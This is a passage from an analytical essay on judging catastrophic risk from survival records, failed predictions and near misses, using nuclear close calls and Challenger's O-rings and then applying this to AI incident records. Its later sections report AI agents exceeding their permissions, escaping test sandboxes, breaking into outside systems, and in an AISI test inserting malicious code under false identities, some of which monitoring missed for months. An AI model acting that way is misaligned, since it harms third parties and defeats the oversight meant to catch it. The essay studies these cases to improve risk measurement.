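The best evidence on the other side is that people respond to danger. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), points to the Cold War, which ended almost without violence although both sides had built thousands of nuclear weapons. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This gives some support to the idea that the hazard falls over time. But Mueller's claim is about what people can do, and restraint helps with AI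 only if people act before the hazard has grown too large.

### Can survival by luck make a world fragile?

Turchin claims in *A Pin and a Balloon* that even a small disturbance could break a world that has lasted by luck. This goes further than saying that the record of years without a catastrophe is uninformative. A new generation of AI is one example of a disturbance the world has not faced before.

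In a simple model, a system breaks when a shock exceeds its strength, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A shock of size 30 then has a 30% chance of breaking it. If we learn that the system has survived shocks of up to size 10, its strength must be between 10 and 100, so the chance that a shock of 30 breaks it falls to 20/90, or about 22%. Its survival is evidence that it is sturdier than we thought, but the larger shock is still dangerous because the system has never faced one that large.

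Turchin's stronger claim needs separate evidence that systems of this kind usually break. Suppose we knew that 99 in 100 of them have a strength below 10, and that the rest have a strength between 10 and 20. Any survivor would then certainly break under a shock of 30. But we could not learn these strengths from the survivor's own history. We would have to study many similar systems, including broken ones, or understand the mechanism well enough to calculate a system's strength.

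Turchin's claim holds only if the system that survived by luck is also weak. Luck doesn't always leave a system weak, since a ship that crosses a minefield without touching a mine is as sound as when it set out. A ship that gets through a storm with a cracked hull, however, may sink in the next one. Applying the claim to AI would require showing that society resembles the second ship, for example by finding serious weaknesses in power grids or hospital networks that human attackers happened to miss. Engineers can look for such weaknesses directly, and what they find will be much better evidence than the number of years without a catastrophe.

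### Predictions of doom that failed

The other common argument is that earlier forecasters of catastrophe were wrong. Mueller lists several failed warnings, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares today's AI forecasts to *The Population Bomb*, in which Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cites the Archbishop of York, who in 1014 told a kingdom overrun by Vikings that the world was nearing its end.

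The post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to Ryan Briggs's version of this argument. It points out that survivors can only see predictions of extinction fail, and concludes, "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." The premise is true, so it is no surprise that every such prediction has failed, but the conclusion does not follow. If ten preachers had each had an independent one in two chance of being right, humanity would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten predictions.

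The premise also applies to few of the famous failed predictions. The famine Ehrlich predicted and the nuclear war Morgenthau predicted would probably both have left many people alive to see them.

A second reply is that many of these predictions had weak grounds. The archbishop expected divine punishment, and the failure of that prophecy is not evidence about software. Briggs answered in the comments that his main point was how closely the claims about AI, though secular, match older prophecies of a messiah. Another reader suggested that people may use familiar stories to describe a real but strange danger. The resemblance is therefore a good reason to check the grounds for a forecast, but it does not show that they are weak.

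Recht thinks the grounds are still weak, and that charts and exponential curves only make them look objective. He also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. If he is right, the scenarios' predictions about what AI will be able to do deserve more attention.

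Even so, failed predictions are some evidence against the people who make them, and the evidence is stronger the more confident they were. Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in a decade, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction will be able to say they were 90% right. That is a fair complaint about a single forecast, since ten years of survival would favour a sceptic who had said 0.1% by only 0.999/0.9, or 1.1 to 1. But if the same forecaster had given a 10% chance to each of twenty independent disasters and none had happened, the odds would favour the sceptic by about 8 to 1. If the forecaster had instead been 95% sure of just one disaster that didn't happen, the odds would be about 20 to 1.

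This evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the forecasters or their methods are the same. Ehrlich's failure is a reason to distrust simple extrapolation of exponential curves, but it gives little reason to distrust forecasts based on tests of how models behave. Lists like Mueller's also have an ordinary selection effect, because he chose warnings that failed and left out those that came true. In addition, a warning that persuaded people to act in time will look false afterwards. Mueller's own view that society can restrain dangerous inventions implies that some warnings should fail in this way.

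Sceptics have track records too. Alexander reminds the psychologist Steven Pinker that in 2022 he doubted larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple arithmetic, which GPT-4 then did. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines the industry critic's claim that technology companies were forcing AI into everything to revive a dying business. Zitron named Google first, but its parent company's revenue rose from $307 billion in 2023 to $403 billion in 2025. These errors are evidence about how well sceptics predict AI's abilities and profits, and only indirectly about whether AI is dangerous.

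Pinker's reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), notes that 2027 was only about six weeks away and that *AI 2027* had called it the most likely year. But its median estimates were somewhat later, and the passage Pinker quotes has AI exterminating humanity in mid-2030. A quiet 2027 would therefore count against the forecast's timing but would be very little evidence about whether AI will eventually cause a catastrophe.

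## What can be learned from disasters that almost happened?

A record without a catastrophe can still contain near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not. Near misses usually far outnumber disasters, which makes them tempting as evidence, but two people can agree on every detail of a near miss and still draw opposite lessons from it.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz give the example of a pilot who avoids a collision. The event is evidence both that aircraft end up on collision courses and that pilots can get out of them, so investigators could stress either the danger or the safety.

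Readers of Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of mishaps with American nuclear weapons, face the same choice. Scholars of accidents who think complex, tightly connected systems are bound to fail eventually can read Sagan's cases as a long run of luck, while those who think a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology almost without accident can read them as proof that the defences held.

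### Two factors in one risk

The two lessons are about different quantities. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of dangerous situations per year, and let $q$ be the chance that one of them becomes a disaster. When disasters are rare,

$$\text{annual risk} \approx \lambda q$$

If aircraft come dangerously close to each other ten times a year at an airport, and one in 1,000 of these encounters ends in a crash, there should be about one crash a century at that airport.

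Now suppose that $k$ dangerous situations arise in $T$ years and none becomes a disaster. If they arise independently and at a steady rate, the likelihood of that record is

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^k}{k!} \times (1-q)^k$$

The first part depends only on $\lambda$ and is largest when $\lambda = k/T$. The second depends only on $q$ and is largest when $q$ is zero. So the number of near misses is evidence about how often danger arises, and their harmless endings are evidence about how likely each was to end in disaster.

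The outcomes of dangerous incidents are evidence about $q$, the probability that such an incident ends in disaster, only if someone has also looked for disasters. Every near miss ends well by definition, so a file of 500 near-collisions would look the same whether there had been no crashes or 50. If there were no crashes, $q$ is probably well below 1%, but if there were 50, it is about 50/550, or 9%.

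### Thirteen close calls and no war

The best-known near misses, usually called "close calls", involve nuclear weapons. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, describes 13 cases since 1962 in which somebody nearly used a nuclear weapon.

As an illustration, suppose the list is complete and each case had the same chance $q$ of escalating. The chance that all 13 ended without a war is $(1-q)^{13}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

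$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

At the usual 95% level, 13 harmless endings therefore rule out only an escalation chance above about 21% in each case. They do little to distinguish between the lower values that people argue about. The chance of no war would be 88% if $q$ were 1% and 25% if $q$ were 10%, so the record favours the lower figure by only 3.5 to 1.

If some cases were more dangerous than others, the limit applies to their average risk. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one of the 13 cases had a 50% chance of leading to war and the other twelve had a 1% chance each, the probability of avoiding war in all 13 was still 44%.

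The annual risk is the product of the two factors. Thirteen cases in the 52 years from 1962 to 2014 is one every four years, and a quarter of 21% is about 5% a year. The rule of three, applied directly to 52 years without a nuclear war, gives about 6% without using the close calls. The answers nearly match because the number of close calls, $k$, cancels out. The estimated rate is $k/T$, the upper limit on $q$ is roughly $3/k$, and their product is roughly $3/T$ for any $k$.

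So a count of close calls does not by itself raise or lower the limit on the risk of war. It becomes useful when there is separate evidence about $q$, which can only come from examining what happened in each case.

### How close did they come?

One near-disaster happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that the Soviet Union had sent four submarines to the Atlantic with authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from central command. On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. Its crew had been out of touch with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun. The best-known account comes from an intelligence officer on board, who said that the captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo and that Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's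 chief of staff, helped to calm him down. The submarine surfaced instead. The officer's account became public about forty years later, and others who served in the flotilla have questioned parts of it.

Whether this was a safeguard or luck depends on what other officers would have done in Arkhipov's place. If most Soviet officers would also have refused to fire, $q$ was small. If refusing took someone of his rank and temperament, the outcome depended on his happening to travel on B-59 rather than on one of the other three boats.

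The second case occurred in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Drollette (2023) discusses such accidents with the journalist who wrote *Command and Control*. One bomb came down by parachute and caught in a tree, and the other ended up under almost 20 feet of mud. Drollette also cites a declassified document in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told officials in 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, a weapons engineer, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a catastrophe.

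An optimist can reply that the switch was there for that purpose and it worked. Engineers can repeatedly test switches of that type to find out how often they fail in a crash, so $q$ for the Goldsboro bomb can be estimated from evidence, though nobody can run such tests on a submarine captain. An explosion in North Carolina would have been terrible but would not necessarily have started a war, so adding Goldsboro to a list of near-launches mixes two risks with different values of $q$.

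Lewis and colleagues think luck played a large part in how their cases turned out. Tertrais (2017) looked at 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *"On the brink"—really?* and came to the opposite view. He found that the people in charge had been prudent, with rare exceptions, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Gavin (2020) is similarly doubtful, and writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

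These sceptics mostly accept that the alarms went off and the bombs fell. They argue that $q$ was low because several more people could have stopped an alarm from leading to a missile launch. This is the right kind of argument, since it rests on how decisions were made rather than how they turned out. Its weakness is that a prudent decision shows only how one person acted on one day. Inferring a low $q$ also requires knowing how reliably the next person would do the same with less time or worse information.

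### The close calls nobody has counted

Everyone in this dispute is working from an incomplete record. For years the American military has counted no more than 32 unintended launches, detonations, thefts and losses of its nuclear weapons. Schlosser told Drollette that the list has errors and omits important events, and that a looser definition of an accident may add hundreds more.

Little is known about past accidents in most nuclear-armed states, according to Chatham House, partly because governments fear exposing weaknesses in their forces. They also often play down the incidents they do admit. In *Too Close for Comfort*, an article that shares its title with a report he co-wrote, Aghlani expects that secrecy still hides other occasions when the world came close to nuclear war. Even open archives help only if a historian recognises the incident, and an alarm that a duty officer dismissed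 in two minutes may have left no written record.

It is natural to conclude that the danger was greater than the known cases suggest. The two-factor model shows why that doesn't follow automatically. If there were more close calls than we know of, there were also more harmless endings:

| Close calls in 52 years | Rate per year | Escalation chance excluded at 95% | Rate times that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
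| 13 | 0.25 | Above 21% | 5.1% |
| 130 | 2.5 | Above 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 1,300 | 25 | Above 0.23% | 5.8% |

Finding a hundred forgotten incidents would hardly change the limit on the annual risk of war. It would show that dangerous incidents were more common than previously known and that each was, on average, less likely to end in war.

The forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* tries to avoid this problem by taking $q$ from other fields, where it says there are about 100 close calls for every disaster. It assumes that there were many more nuclear close calls than we know of, and concludes that nuclear war was very probable and that we live in an unlikely world that escaped it. The 13 known close calls don't support this conclusion, because at 100 to 1 the chance that none of them would lead to war is 88%. It would take about 300 close calls to bring that chance down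 to 5%.

If there really were 1,000 close calls without a war, the borrowed ratio would itself be in doubt. That record is almost 8,000 times more likely if the true ratio for nuclear weapons is 1,000 to 1 than if it is 100 to 1. Someone would need very good evidence that nuclear alarms resemble, say, factory accidents before rejecting the lower $q$.

Missing cases matter more when an incident's seriousness affects whether we know about it. If governments have released the embarrassing but harmless incidents and kept the closest calls secret, the average $q$ among the known cases is too low. It could also be too high, because people write memoirs and newspaper articles about the most frightening incidents but not about false alarms that everybody recognised at once. We can't tell which bias is stronger by comparing known cases. A complete log from even one early-warning centre would help,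 because it would include every alarm, however frightening.

### When the disaster would leave nobody to count

These are all ordinary filters, since a nuclear war would probably have left survivors. Even a war that killed everyone would not necessarily change the inference, as the earlier model of the Cold War showed.

The two-factor model shows what is in dispute when a disaster would kill everyone. Suppose one world meets 13 dangerous situations, each almost certain to end harmlessly, and another meets 130 on average, nine in ten of which would kill everyone. Survivors in the second world will also find about 13 near misses in the records. A person who takes survival for granted can't tell the worlds apart, because the count then depends only on $\lambda(1-q)$, the rate of situations that end harmlessly.

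The full calculation does distinguish the two worlds. The chance of surviving the second world's history is $e^{-117}$, or less than one in $10^{50}$, so somebody who finds 13 near misses should be practically certain of living in the first. As with Thomas's supervolcano, the harmless endings still count as evidence, and the limit of 21% still holds.

Aviation investigators, however, can count both crashes and near-collisions and divide one by the other. Nobody can do that for extinction, so the record can give only an upper limit on $q$, not an estimate, no matter how many near misses it contains.

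### How people judge a narrow escape

People can misread a near miss without any theory of observers. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and their colleagues have tested this in a series of experiments, most of which used imaginary scenarios.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. In one version the manager's decisions led to success, in another to failure, and in a third the mission escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

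In a second set of experiments, participants had to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, though they did not seem to think failure had become statistically less likely.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examines how near misses affect people's decisions about protecting their homes and themselves. About 100 MBA students and people with an interest in risk imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane zone and decided whether to insure it against floods. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), one group heard nothing about past storms,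 another heard of a near miss the year before, and the third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy insurance. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that this was true of experts in risk and natural disasters as well as the general public. A second study asked about evacuating before a hurricane and varied the stated probability of damage. Near misses again made people less willing to protect themselves.

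A homeowner who doesn't know how well a house withstands storms learns something about $q$ when it survives three of them, and may reasonably worry less. Worrying less is a mistake when the probability of damage is already known. If a house is known to have a 20% chance of damage in each hurricane, the chance is still 20% after three escapes. The evacuation study is better evidence of a mistake than the insurance study because its participants were given the odds.

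Near misses can also make people more cautious. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that were avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. A hurricane that turns away and damages nothing is likely to be seen as a resilient near miss. People who learn how it nearly caused harm see it as a vulnerable one, and they take more precautions than people who saw only the harmless ending. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found the same pattern for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

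This helps to explain the dispute over nuclear close calls. An account that emphasizes how close we came to disaster encourages the vulnerable reading, while one that emphasizes the officers' prudence encourages the resilient reading, even if both describe the same night. But people who feel vulnerable don't necessarily judge the risk accurately. They could pay too much for insurance as easily as people who feel resilient could go without it.

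The findings vary between people and settings. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used a ten-item scale, developed with 298 online respondents, and found that some people are generally more inclined than others to see near misses as signs of vulnerability. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses affected supply and demand in an experimental insurance market, where people had to guess what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued the risk. Dillon also cites research on two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after people had evacuated, but this played only a minor role in their decisions when Fran approached later that year.

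ScienceBlog reports that a study of NASA, co-written by Peter Madsen, found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. This is good for safety but makes counts of near misses harder to interpret, because a rise in reports may mean that people are paying more attention rather than that the danger has grown.

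### The flights missing from the Challenger chart

People who take near misses seriously can still go wrong if they look only at near misses. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, spent three hours discussing whether to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was 31°F (about −1°C). The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F, and some engineers feared that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, would not seal properly in the cold.

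Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the meeting written by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The participants had a chart of the seven flights on which O-rings in these joints had suffered heat damage. The points formed a rough U, with the most damage on the coldest flight and the next most on the warmest. The group concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect, though some of them, including the engineer Roger Boisjoly, still believed on physical grounds that temperature mattered. Morton Thiokol recommended a launch. Hot gas leaked through a joint, the shuttle broke up, and all seven people on board died.

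The chart left out the flights with no damage, because the engineers thought these had nothing to say about temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident identified this as a mistake. For the 23 earlier flights with data, the full picture is:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

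The engineers had only the middle column, where four cold flights and three warm ones look like a fairly even split. With the last column, it is clear that every cold launch damaged the seals and that most warm ones did not. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4}{23 \times 22 \times 21 \times 20} \approx 0.004$$

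or about 1 in 250. A chart of damaged flights can show whether the damage was worse in the cold, but not whether damage was more common in the cold. The mistaken reading also hung on very little. Cherry wonders whether the engineers would have seen the trend if the warmest damaged flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used all 23 flights to estimate how the chance of damage to each of the six O-rings depended on temperature. With $t$ in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted curve is

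$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 5.085 - 0.1156\,t$$

At 60°F this gives a 14% chance of damage per ring, or about one of the six rings per flight. At 31°F it gives 82%, or about five of the six.

O-ring damage was still only a near miss, since all 23 flights had returned safely. To estimate the chance of a disaster, the statisticians broke the failure of a joint into steps, in which hot gas erodes the first O-ring, gets past it, and then does the same to the backup ring. They combined the chances of these steps and put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The 31°F estimate is for a temperature 22 degrees below that of any flight in the data, so the exact figure depends heavily on whether the same curve holds in colder weather, but the case for waiting did not depend on an exact figure.

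The record of successful flights alone was much less useful. By the method used for the 13 close calls, 23 flights without a catastrophe rule out only risks above about 12% per flight, and they do not show whether the risk was higher on cold days than on warm ones.

Like the engineers' chart, lists of nuclear close calls leave out the times when nothing went wrong. Suppose half the cases on a list happened during international crises. That would be alarming if crises took up 2% of the period, but unremarkable if they took up half of it. The list alone doesn't show how much of the period was spent in crisis.

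### Learning from one event or none

The O-ring analysis estimated the risk of something that had never happened by studying the events that would have to come before it. March, Sproull and Tamuz recommend this approach to organisations whose important events are too rare to learn much from by counting them. They suggest recording many details of each event, not just its outcome, and treating what happened as one draw from the many things that could have happened. People can then learn from "near-histories", which are events that almost took place, and from "hypothetical histories", such as simulations.

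One way to study a false nuclear alarm is to ask how many checks stood between the alarm and a launch, and how often each check fails. Suppose there are three checks and each one misses a false alarm 10% of the time. If they fail independently, one false alarm in 1,000 gets past all three. Exercises could test each check hundreds of times, so researchers could estimate its failure rate without waiting for a war.

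Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards understates the risk if the safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose three checks follow every alarm, and each fails 10% of the time in calm periods but half the time in a crisis, when everyone expects an attack. If one alarm in 20 comes during a crisis, each check fails 12% of the time overall. An auditor who multiplied those overall rates would put the chance of all three failing at about 1 in 580. The true figure is about 1 in 140, and nearly nine-tenths of that risk comes from the few alarms during crises. Challenger's backup seals were also likely to fail along with the primary ones, because the cold that stiffened the first ring also stiffened the second. Anyone assessing near misses involving AI would likewise need to know whether the safeguards that held could all have failed for the same reason.

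March and colleagues also warn that a detailed story can persuade without being right. They call learning "reliable" when it gives an organisation a shared understanding of its experience, and "valid" when that understanding helps the organisation predict and control what happens next. The group that discussed Challenger's launch had data, a chart and, by the end of the evening, an official recommendation, but a reliable process can produce all of these from the wrong sample.

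## Which AI failures reach the record, and can the count be corrected?

NASA had data on the undamaged shuttle flights, so statisticians could add them to the Challenger chart. Nobody has a complete list of AI failures from which to make a similar correction. The public records hold only the failures that passed through several filters.

### From failure to record

A failure usually reaches a public database only if a company has released the model, somebody notices the failure, somebody traces it to AI, somebody discloses it, and the database accepts it. If half of the failures that reached each of these five stages got through it, about 31 in every 1,000 would reach the record. If companies then disclosed every failure they knew of instead of half, the count would double even though AI had become no more dangerous.

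Many failures happen in models that the public never uses. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources who say that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have debated keeping future models for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic already uses heavily for its own coding but doesn't plan to release. A count of failures in public use is therefore too low and mostly covers weaker systems.

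Testing before release also keeps failures out of the record. A fault that testers find and fix never harms a customer, so a count of harm should leave it out, but a count of how often models misbehave should include it and would be far larger. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases, most of which had caused no known harm.

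That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, however, because testers deliberately provoke some of the misbehaviour. One model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but in those tests it could not complete the task without escaping. A million such runs would produce about 15,000 attempts, and a company that doubled the number of runs would find about twice as many.

Failures that nobody notices also make the count too low. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026, but Anthropic found out only in August. Failures that cause visible damage are easier to notice, so the failures people notice are probably worse than average.

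The next filter is attribution. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face recognised the attack as the work of an AI agent and stopped it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack with its own test. A victim with less expertise might have logged an ordinary break-in. Missed attributions like this lower the count, while blaming AI for a human mistake or calling a genuine video a deepfake raises it.

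Even when a company knows what happened, it may not disclose it. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean they had had no similar incidents. By 10 August, Meta had disclosed similar behaviour in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Silence lowers the number of recorded incidents and makes open companies look more dangerous than secretive ones.

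### What the main records count

The last filter is the database's own rules. The AI Incident Database is a public archive built from news stories, court filings and other documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The database can include a case where a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The editors also normally leave out errors confined to testing.

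These rules make it hard to judge built-in safeguards from the database. Suppose 1,000 robots malfunction, their safeguards stop 990 of them, bystanders stop 5, and the other 5 injure someone. The database could hold only the last ten cases. If it held all ten, half of its entries would be injuries, although only 1 in 200 malfunctions injured anyone.

Near misses also seem scarce in the database. In one set of 100 entries that the AI Incident Database has classified, 41 were harmful events, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The forum post on nuclear close calls used a ratio from other fields of 100 near misses for every harmful event. If that ratio held for AI, a near miss would be about 270 times less likely than a harmful event to enter this set. The ratio may not suit AI, because the database includes quite minor harms. But a complete record would probably not contain almost three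 times as many harms as near misses.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor based on news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates "incidents", which caused actual harm, from "hazards", which could plausibly have led to harm and include near misses among other events. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and the OECD gives two different figures for the average number of incidents and hazards this yields, about 10 and about 30.

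The monitor can also count an event twice. It adds news articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. For example, Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later, on 21 July.

Both records depend heavily on publicity. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reports to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. They warn that a lack of entries for a country or industry is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

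Legal duties could add cases to the record that journalists never hear about. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities, and a separate article covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's draft guidance on the high-risk duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the Act's definition, which covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies need not report a near miss under this duty because it led to none of these harms.

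The European Commission originally said that the duty for high-risk systems would apply from August 2026. VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets* reports that a later package, the Digital Omnibus, has changed that timetable, which may delay the first reports.

California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The law still covers some near misses, because it includes dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. In August 2026, a state official told a hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

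The text of the law on Counsel Stack gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The duty therefore doesn't cover failures that nobody discovers, and it might discourage a company from looking for them. California does collect some information about unreleased models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so they don't add to the public record.

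### A failure that became public

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case in August 2026 that shows how much can depend on chance. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

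AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one test system about three days after the behaviour began. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise itself. After the alert, staff reviewed all 122 runs and found the other cases. Without that alert, they might have missed all ten.

The case was easy to attribute because the agents were AISI's own. AISI also had good reason to publish, since its job is to find such behaviour and it wanted other testers to learn from the case. A company with customers and competitors might not have published. The case would probably qualify as a near miss for the AI Incident Database, because a person outside the system stopped the code. If the test environment had blocked the agent's attempt instead, the case would probably not have qualified.

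Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These results can't be used as a general rate of misbehaviour, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

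A single published case is also weak evidence about how often similar events happen elsewhere. If 100 organisations each had a 1% chance of such an incident and would all publish if it happened, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one report. But far fewer organisations test models at this level, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed related incidents that summer. Several reports from such a small group are much stronger evidence that the problem is not limited to AISI.

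Once one organisation reports an incident, others have more reason to search their files and less reason to keep quiet, so reports can arrive together even if the incidents happened at different times. The July reports are therefore not evidence that models suddenly became worse that month. One of Anthropic's cases dated from January, and OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. A search like this is a better guide to frequency than the original alert, because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Planned experiments are better still. AISI's *Blog* summarises one from September 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than the company's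 earlier models.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The second list caught 24 of the 120 incidents on the first, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all incidents, the total is 80/0.2, or 400. In general, for lists of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $m$ incidents in common,

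$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The two lists together contain 176 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 224.

This assumes that the lists cover the same kind of event over the same period, that editors match the shared entries correctly, and that appearing on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to appear on the other. The estimate can be badly wrong if any of these assumptions fails:

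| What produced the two lists | True total | Number in common | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches of all incidents | 400 | 24 | 400 |
| Independent searches of the 400 incidents that made the news | 4,000 | 24 | 400 |
| Searches that specialise in different industries | 400 | 6 | 1,600 |
| Independent searches, but editors miss half the matches | 400 | 12 | 800 |

The second row is the main worry for AI. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on the press, so news coverage makes an incident more likely to appear in both, and incidents without coverage are likely to be missing from both. The formula then estimates only the number of newsworthy incidents. The two records also define incidents differently, so an analyst would first have to find the incidents that meet both definitions.

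Adding a third list helps measure the dependence between pairs of lists, but it cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of the three. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as insurance claims or companies' internal logs.

### Correcting for the chance of being recorded

If analysts know the chance that an incident gets recorded, they can weight the recorded cases. An incident that had a one in ten chance of reaching the database counts as ten. Suppose a database holds 50 incidents from English-speaking countries, where it records half, and 10 from other countries, where it records 1 in 20. The weighted totals are 100 and 200, so most incidents happened in the countries that supplied a sixth of the entries.

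The correction's accuracy depends on the estimated chances of an incident being recorded. If the database actually records 1 in 50 incidents in the other countries, their total is 500 instead of 200. Weighting also can't correct for cases that had no chance of being recorded, such as failures inside a company that never discloses anything, because the recorded cases can't represent them.

A different problem arises when the recorded incidents are unusual in ways nobody has measured. The economist James Heckman developed a correction for this in the 1970s, partly to study wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. His method uses one equation for the outcome and another for whether a case enters the data. Applied to incidents, the outcome might be their severity. If the unexplained parts of the two equations have a correlation $\rho$ and follow a normal distribution,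 the recorded cases are on average too severe by

$$\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

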